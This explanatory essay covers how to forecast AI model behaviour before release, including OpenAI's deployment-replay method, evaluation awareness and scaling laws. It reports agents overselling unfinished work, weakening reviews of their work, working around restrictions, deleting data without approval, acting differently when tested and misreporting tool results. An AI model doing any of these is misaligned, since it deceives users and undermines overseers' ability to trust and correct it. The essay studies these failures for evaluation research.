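The method's most important assumption is that the test requests and the later requests come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, and they point out that adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. Each line is based on only ten points, so a forecast can change a lot from one test set to another. The experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, such as from 1,000 requests to a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight over the billions of requests that a popular model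 receives. The method also requires deciding in advance which behaviour to look for. Replaying past conversations with a new model can also hardly catch risks that appear once in tens of millions of conversations, The Decoder reports.

### Uses that nobody tried

A large sample doesn't help much if it comes from a setting too unlike the new one. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research group Transluce used a language model to review 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In a public collection called SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case of overselling, such as an agent declaring unfinished work complete, and 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening the review of its work without permission. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. Someone with only Transluce's sessions, of which there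 were more than 3,600, could have confidently estimated both rates at well below 1% and been badly wrong about SWE-chat. The sessions came from different users, and different models worked on different parts of the data, so the figures don't show what caused the gap.

Averages can hide similar gaps within one organisation. Suppose a department makes 0.9% of a hospital's requests and the tool fails on every one. In a trial of 300 requests from the whole hospital, there is a 7% chance that none comes from that department, in which case the trial would miss these failures. To bound the failure rate at 1% in each of 20 departments, the hospital needs 300 trials without a failure in each, or 6,000 in all. If each department makes ten kinds of request that might fail separately, the total rises to 60,000.

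Nobody has a complete list of what people will do with a general-purpose language model, so its developer must choose what to test without knowing the full range of uses. In its account of simulating deployment, OpenAI says that traditional tests require the company to know which harms to measure, and that they favour contexts where problems have occurred before. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how often those problems occur across all uses.

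Systems also change after a trial. If a vendor replaces the model behind a summary tool, or even changes a setting, the hospital is no longer using the system it tested. The jump in GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with a different harness shows how large the effect of such changes can be. Users may also check summaries less carefully once they trust the tool, or start using it for work outside the pilot when a newer model seems capable of it.

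A new ability can make old tests obsolete. OpenAI says that its earlier models would usually stop and return to the user when they met a technical restriction, while its long-running model often kept looking for a way around it. Tests designed for models that stop early are unlikely to reveal what a persistent one will do. Persistence is also a problem for safeguards that approve one action at a time, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would not have allowed.

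The usual remedy is a staged release like OpenAI's, and there is some evidence that it works. When OpenAI improved its model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. However, a staged release works only if somebody notices the failure and the damage is small enough to repair, and it doesn't protect the first person to encounter a failure that no one has seen before.

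### Tests that models recognise

A model may also behave differently in a trial because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. A language model reads its surroundings as part of its input, whereas a drug has the same chemistry in a clinical trial as in a pharmacy. Artificial file names, an implausible task or a conveniently placed temptation can all indicate a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to 20.6% in experimental models. Some models searched for the files that would grade their work.

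Models may behave better when they recognise a test, which would make the results look too good. Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed this recognition and less common when they induced it.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, November 2026) found the opposite. It compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. The researchers matched these tests with decisions from real use that depended on a comparable distinction. All six models had lower success rates in the tests than in real use, so someone who relied on the tests would have expected worse behaviour than users got.

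Hsu and Arnesen then varied what the models were told. Adding a statement that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Adding a description of the test's purpose changed success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and production was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. The experiment shows that a belief about the objective can change a test score. However, the link between wrong beliefs and the gap is a correlation across only six models, and Hsu and Arnesen say only that such beliefs may explain the gap.

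This may explain why the two findings differ. A model that treats a scenario as a test of its honesty has a reason to be careful, while one that treats it as a test of skill may ignore a warning in order to finish the job. Results for another model fit this explanation. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated it as a test of its boundaries. If the explanation is right, a forecaster can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because the error can go in either direction.

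*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey also presented at ICML, discusses three remedies for models recognizing that they are being tested. Developers can make tests resemble real use, keep information about tests out of the training data, or suppress the model's awareness of being tested. OpenAI draws many of its tests from real traffic, which should make them hard to tell from real work. But even a test that a model mistakes for real work may not represent the work it will do later. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security system in a test and is fully convinced the work is real. If the company later uses the model for a different security job, the test result may not predict how well it performs.

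It is also hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it examined, and warns that monitoring a model's output would systematically miss unstated awareness. Hsu and Arnesen's approach avoids this problem by comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in production. OpenAI has begun to track this difference. The comparison needs production data, so it can correct the forecast for a later release but not for a model's first use.

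A live pilot like ChatEHR's largely avoids the problem, because the patients and requests are real and little in the input reveals that the hospital is still deciding whether to adopt the system. The problem is worst in simulated trials, which developers use mainly when a live trial would be too dangerous.

### When one failure is too many

A live trial can reveal a failure only by letting it happen. That is acceptable for a summary that a physician checks against the record, but not for an error that could kill many people. A live trial large enough to rule out such errors could also cause several of them. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of *p* takes 3/*p* runs without a failure, and a system that really has that failure rate will fail three times on average in that many runs.

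The number of runs needed also grows with the stakes. If a disaster would do 10 million times as much harm as a single use of a tool does good, the tool is worth using only if disasters happen less than once in 10 million uses. Showing this by trial takes 30 million uses without a disaster. If no failure is acceptable, no number of runs is enough, because 3/*n* never reaches zero.

One option is to change the system so that its failures can be caught. Suppose an agent that writes prescriptions makes a lethal error once in 10,000 cases, and a pharmacist who reviews every prescription catches 99% of lethal errors. A lethal error would then reach a patient about once in a million prescriptions. The hospital can measure the agent's error rate with tens of thousands of supervised prescriptions and the pharmacist's miss rate with a few hundred deliberate errors, instead of observing millions of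 patients. But a deliberate error may be easier to spot than a real one. If the agent's worst mistakes are also the most plausible, the pharmacist will miss more than 1% of them, and multiplying the two measured rates will give a figure that is too low. The separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discuss have the same weakness.

Mathematical proof is another option. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that life-critical computer systems, such as those in civil aircraft, need formal validation. They say this is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start, with few interacting parts and failures that are simple to model. A large neural network is close to the opposite. A guardrail of the kind Worden recommends could meet these design requirements. Engineers could prove, for example, that it blocks every prescription above a fixed dose, but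 it would still let through a normal dose of the wrong drug.

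## Replaying past use before a release

A developer can also give a new model real work without letting anyone act on the results. If people have used an earlier model, the developer can send their recorded requests to the new one. A lethal dose prescribed during this replay would harm nobody. Replay is arguably the best substitute for a live trial because the requests come from users, and each kind of request appears about as often as it does in actual use.

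OpenAI calls its version *deployment simulation* and uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
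2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kind to the list of known ones, fix the instructions that a language model will use to recognise each kind, and count the cases. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast.
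5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

If 12 of 100,000 replayed replies contain harassment, for example, the forecast is 12 per 100,000 in real use. Here *r*(new → old) is the rate when the new model answers requests from the old model's conversations, and *r*(new) is its rate after release. The method relies on these two rates being close, and the fifth step is to check whether they were.

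### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts and any conversation with an attached file.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts for 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful replies, such as harassment or extremist propaganda, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a job. They registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked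 at the outcomes.

The forecasts were compared with two other ways of predicting the rates. The first was to assume that each rate would be the same as for the previous model. The second was to use OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which are real requests that earlier models handled badly. That test covers nine of the harmful-content categories.

Replay was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall when the change was large. Across the three changes of model, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right for 12 of them and the difficult prompts for 7. This gap slightly overstates replay's advantage, because three of the prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model answered the difficult prompts unsafely and they therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right for 9 of 10 and the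 prompts for 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, both methods were close to chance, with replay right 8 times and the prompts 9 times.

Predicting the rates themselves proved harder. A few of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
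| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts in the first two rows are impressive. Replay predicted a threefold rise in false reports about tools, and that rise occurred. The largest error is in the last row, for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay underestimated the rate 21-fold, whereas assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

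Over all three releases the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. An error of this size is tolerable when rates run from about one per 100,000 to several hundred, but assuming no change is often just as accurate. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the outcome. If a behaviour turned up *K* times in *N* replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the penalty was

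−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)].

By this score, replay beat the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours but did slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two times in three. The p-value was 0.20 until the researchers found a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

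This isn't strong evidence against replay either. Common behaviours largely determine the score, and without the made-up facts replay would have come out ahead. The forecasts of 20 April also clearly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). The researchers then found a mistake in how they had converted the prompts' results into rates, and correcting it narrowed replay's lead (p = 0.047). They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count the final result as confirmation. The forecasts from before the release did not clearly beat either of the other methods.

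Williams and colleagues note that replay was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and these are the changes a developer most needs to know about. However, choosing those 11 favours replay, because the no-change assumption is wrong about all of them by definition. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has only the forecasts, and cannot yet know which rates will change this much. Replay forecast that 8 of the 20 rates would differ from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those 8 then moved in the forecast direction and three the other way.

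The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a shorter record. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in hindsight that their audit would have caught it before release. This result is encouraging because the older model's conversations contained no examples to copy, but it covers only one, fairly common behaviour. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. The researchers conclude that any new kind of misalignment occurs in no more than about 3 per 100,000 replies, assuming the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times in the sample.

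### Where the errors come from

A replay can go wrong because users' requests have changed since the old model's time, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. The researchers separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on requests from its own real conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

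The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using older requests, since the model and the simulation stay the same and only the requests differ. The second measures how badly the simulation imitates the real product, since the model and the source of the requests stay the same. These two errors can partly cancel. If old requests double a rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

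Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had imitated the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. OpenAI considers this good news because fixing software is easier than predicting what users will do.

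These favorable results may not hold for other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart and did similar work, so requests had little time to change. Even so, the rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions explain some of that variation, but the researchers think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

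OpenAI has kept using replay while fixing its flaws. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, described replay in April as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported in July that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. This check is useful and needs no new release, but it tests only how well replay imitates real use. OpenAI now also compares replays of the new and old models on the same requests, so that any bias common to both cancels out.

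The same report says that OpenAI couldn't fairly score its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. The fifth step therefore failed at the first release after the study, and the blind test of replay on ChatGPT conversations still relied on GPT-5.4.

### Systems that use tools

Agents are much harder to replay than chatbots. An agent that writes software may make hundreds of tool calls in one job to read files, run programs and contact other machines. By the time of the replay, those files and machines have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would bring back the danger that replay is meant to avoid.

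Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the two apart.

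One forecast of this kind proved roughly right in real use. Replays of staff sessions suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. When OpenAI monitored its staff's actual use of the model, it found increases of similar size.

The imitation of real use can fail with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 staff tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for behaviour at least this serious, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. In the ChatGPT study, a detector had classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones. Astra still did better than Sol when OpenAI excluded the tasks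 in which either model showed such awareness, but this is reassuring only if the models' reasoning reveals it in most cases. Forecasters can trust the comparison between the two models more than either model's rate of flags.

### Replay with public conversations

Most people who want a forecast don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given behaviour, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

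That result is better than the age of the data would suggest. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat at close to its real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected with tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting, so they give a model few chances to misreport a long job.

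Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the language model that graded the replies couldn't see this reasoning, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. An outside evaluator could therefore use public conversations to compare chatbots roughly, but they would hardly be enough to approve an agent.

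### Requests that are not in the records

A hospital buying its first summary tool has patient records but no past staff requests to replay. Public chats are unlikely to help much, since few people write to a free chatbot the way a nurse writes at the end of a shift. The hospital can use replay only after somebody has run a pilot. A hospital that already uses a tool like ChatEHR could replay its clinicians' requests before the vendor changes the model. This would address one of the main weaknesses of relying on an old trial.

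Even good records only show how people used the old model. Each replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model's answer. Early experiments with longer replays did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but they can't show what would happen with a much better model. If users learn that a model can run a project for a week, they will give it week-long projects, and the old conversations will contain none. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that replay would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

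The comparison after release also won't reveal deception that the graders can't recognise, because the same graders judge the replayed and the real conversations. Such deception will be missing from both counts, and the forecast will look accurate. The graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

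Replays can't measure rare harms because a harm can occur in real use without appearing in the sample, which is also the reason for the rule of three. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous kinds of request more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for this. If requests about weapons make up one in 1,000 messages and researchers make them half of the sample, each failure among them should count as 1/500 of a failure. This makes better use of a limited number of replays, but it can't reveal a harm that depends on a new ability if none of the old requests would lead the model to use that ability.

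## Predicting from the results of other models and other tests

A hospital with no past requests to replay can still look at published results, which were plentiful by 2026. Developers routinely reported a leading model's scores on dozens of benchmarks, and many earlier models had scores on the same ones. If the results follow regular patterns, most of them can be predicted from the others instead of measured. Researchers have found two such patterns. A model's average error at guessing text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training, and a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others.

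### Scaling laws for loss

Language models begin with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The usual measure of error at this stage is the *loss*, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a sample.

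Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that one formula described the losses well:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of small runs. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, so doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by about a fifth, and doubling the data shrinks the third by slightly less. Developers fit such formulas to data, although some theorists try to derive them from first principles.

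If a developer increases parameters and data together, the formula reduces roughly to one with computing power, C, as the only input:

L = E + a/Cᵇ

Suppose that a developer has trained three small models and wants to know the loss of one that would take 10²⁴ operations to train.

| Training operations | Loss | Fall from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.70 | |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.30 | 0.40 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.98 | 0.32 |

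The second fall is 0.8 times the first. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the fall by 0.8 again, so the next four falls are 0.256, 0.205, 0.164 and 0.131. They add up to 0.756, which gives a forecast of about 2.22 for a run with 10,000 times the computing power of the largest so far. If the falls after the third run continued forever, they would add up to 1.28, so E is 1.70.

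A forecast this far ahead is sensitive to small errors. If the third loss had been 2.99, the second fall would be only 0.775 times the first and the forecast would be about 2.31. Changing the loss of one small run by 0.01 changes the forecast for the large run by 0.08, which is why developers fit the curve to more than three runs.

### From loss to a finished task

A buyer wants to know whether a system will complete tasks, and loss is only an indirect measure of that. OpenAI tried to predict both in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict GPT-4's loss on a sample of the company's own code, and the prediction was very close.

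OpenAI then predicted success on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The quantity it extrapolated was the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that produce a working program:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α/Cᵏ

OpenAI registered its forecasts before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The formula also covers only problems that the small models sometimes solve, because nobody can estimate the logarithm of a pass rate from attempts that all fail. It therefore couldn't predict when a model would first do something that smaller models never do.

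On another task, Hindsight Neglect, extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted a decline, but GPT-4 did better. The task describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether the bet was a good decision given what the person knew at the time. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, apparently because they judged the decision by its result.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the difficulty. The researchers studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. A multiple-choice score depends on the probability of the right answer and on the probabilities of the particular wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.08, so it gets the question right. A larger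 model gives them 0.15 and 0.20. The loss on the right answer falls from 2.30 to 1.90, but the score drops from 1 to 0. To predict the score, a forecaster must also predict how the wrong answers' probabilities change with model size, and these fluctuate much more than the right answer's. The researchers found that each step in converting log probabilities to a mark of right or wrong weakened the link with computing power.

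Long jobs cause a different problem, because a small error in forecasting the success rate per step can produce a large error in forecasting the share of finished jobs. If a job has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of its jobs, and one that manages 99% finishes 61%.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that task scores improved almost linearly with falling loss in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores got worse, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a new task has a smooth curve, and has to run a range of models on it to check.

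### The break of 2026

Even the loss has become harder to predict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's models and argued that developers should use loss as the measure for shared safety standards. Pachocki thinks most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model would have a loss of 0.91 if it gave every correct token a probability of 40%, and 0.76 if it gave each one 47%.

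METR fitted a trend to these figures, which cover 13 models and a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the older trend for nine months would have given a predicted fall of 0.017, compared with 0.117 on the newer trend. Standard scaling laws suggested a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before.

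Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the size of the break at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's sample is small and that the figures may not account for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

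If the break is real, it may show OpenAI catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It may then have fixed those problems, applied two years of research at once and used computing power that it couldn't use before. If so, extending the steep part of the curve would be as risky as extending the flat part was.

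On either account, the scaling law failed to predict the break because it describes one recipe for training, and OpenAI changed the recipe. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in computing power and the newer methods a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, a law fitted to the 2019 recipe would overstate the computing power a model needed in 2025 by a factor of about 44. A developer can use a scaling law with some confidence for the next run of a recipe it already has, but to forecast models two years away it must also forecast what researchers will invent.

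### Equal loss, unequal ability

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but loss doesn't depend on this second stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Loss also hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 could do far more.

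The two measures sped up at different times. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. That was almost two years before the break in OpenAI's loss. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) adds that only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers see no break in the index to match the one in the loss in early 2026. Someone who forecast capability from OpenAI's loss alone would have missed the 2024 acceleration and predicted one in 2026 that the index doesn't show.

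METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long reply to work through a problem, a skill that raises benchmark scores but that loss does not measure. Their hypothesis fits the comparison of GPT-4o and o3. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero.

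Loss is still a good indicator of how well models seem to work in practice, according to Raschka. But the relationship is too loose to predict which abilities will appear at a given loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but gives no formula for predicting which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

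### Filling in a table of scores

A forecaster can use models' benchmark scores instead of their loss. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) called their method *observational scaling laws* because it uses published results from existing models and requires no new training. They summarised each model's results on standard benchmarks in a few numbers, then fitted a curve relating those numbers to success at a harder task, such as working as an agent. Because the curve is based on measured ability rather than computing power, it can cover models trained in very different ways.

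The approach works because tables of scores are repetitive. A table has *rank* 2 if every row is a mixture of the same two rows. Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 88 | 48 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 52 | 62 |
| New | 80 | 70 | ? | ? |

Each of C's scores equals A's plus a quarter of B's. If the new model also follows the pattern, its row is *x* times A's plus *y* times B's, and the two known scores determine both numbers:

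40*x* + 80*y* = 80

20*x* + 80*y* = 70

The solution is *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.75, so the forecast is 81 for coding and 61 for long documents. The knowledge score alone would not have been enough, because a model with twice A's scores would get 80 for knowledge and 100 for long documents, while a model identical to B would get 80 and 48.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) applied the same idea to 84 models and 133 benchmarks in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. Public sources supplied only 2,604 of the possible scores, or 23.3%. They hid some of these scores and recovered them most accurately using two factors. The first is something like general ability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics.

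Their method, BenchPress, first replaces each percentage score *s* with ln(*s*/(100 − *s*)). This spreads out scores near 0 and 100, where models bunch together. It then puts all benchmarks on a common scale and predicts the result of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

overall average + strength of *m* + easiness of *b* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂.

The strength of *m* is how far the model's average score lies above or below the overall average, and the easiness of *b* is the same difference for the benchmark. Each model has two *u*s and each benchmark has two *v*s, and their products correct for models that are unusually good at some kinds of test. To fit the known scores, the computer alternates between adjusting the *u*s with the *v*s held constant and adjusting the *v*s with the *u*s held constant. A small penalty on large values stops it from fitting noise. The last step converts the result back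 to a percentage.

With half of a model's known scores hidden, the median error was 4.6 points. Accuracy improved sharply over the first few known scores, and five turned out to be enough for a useful forecast:

| Five known scores | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| The most informative five benchmarks | 3.93 |
| Five chosen from a cheaper list | 4.55 |
| Five for a newly released model, using only older data | 4.83 |

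The last row is the best guide to a real forecast, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, each from a table that predated the model's release. They chose the most informative five using the same table on which they measured the error, which makes that error look smaller. The last row's median error of 4.83 points is respectable, since repeating a benchmark can change a score by one to three points and using a different harness can change it by more than five. A few of the errors are very large, however, so BenchPress attaches a range to each prediction, based partly on how much other prediction methods disagree about it. BenchPress also works only with total scores, so predicting which items a model will fail is left to methods that measure the demands of each item.

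Some of the evidence for two factors is weaker than it looks. Two factors explain more than 90% of the variation between models in the parts of the table with no gaps, but the complete part with the most benchmarks (13) contains only six models. Once researchers subtract the averages, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so it isn't surprising that two factors account for most of the variation. The successful recovery of hidden scores is stronger evidence for two factors.

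### Whether tests of paid work measure something else

Most benchmarks resemble exams, but an employer would rather know how well a system does a job. Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work, such as GDPval, which consists of professional tasks, and τ³-Banking, in which an agent must use tools over many steps. If these *economic benchmarks* measure only what the exams already measure, an employer can predict a system's results on them from its exam scores. Zhu (2026) tested this in two ways in *One Capability or Many?*, with opposite results.

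Zhu used a public leaderboard from July 2026 on which one operator runs every model with the same harness. It had complete results for 96 configurations (each a model at a particular setting) on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance.

In the structural test, Zhu removed what all twelve benchmarks have in common and checked whether the economic ones formed a group of their own. They did not. A single factor was enough by the rule Zhu had chosen, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

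The predictive test hides the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicts them from the other eleven. With linear formulas, which predicted best, summarising the eleven in three numbers gave better predictions than summarising them in one. If all the benchmarks measured one ability, a single number would have been enough. The gain was small. Mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. With methods based on decision trees, the single number did better.

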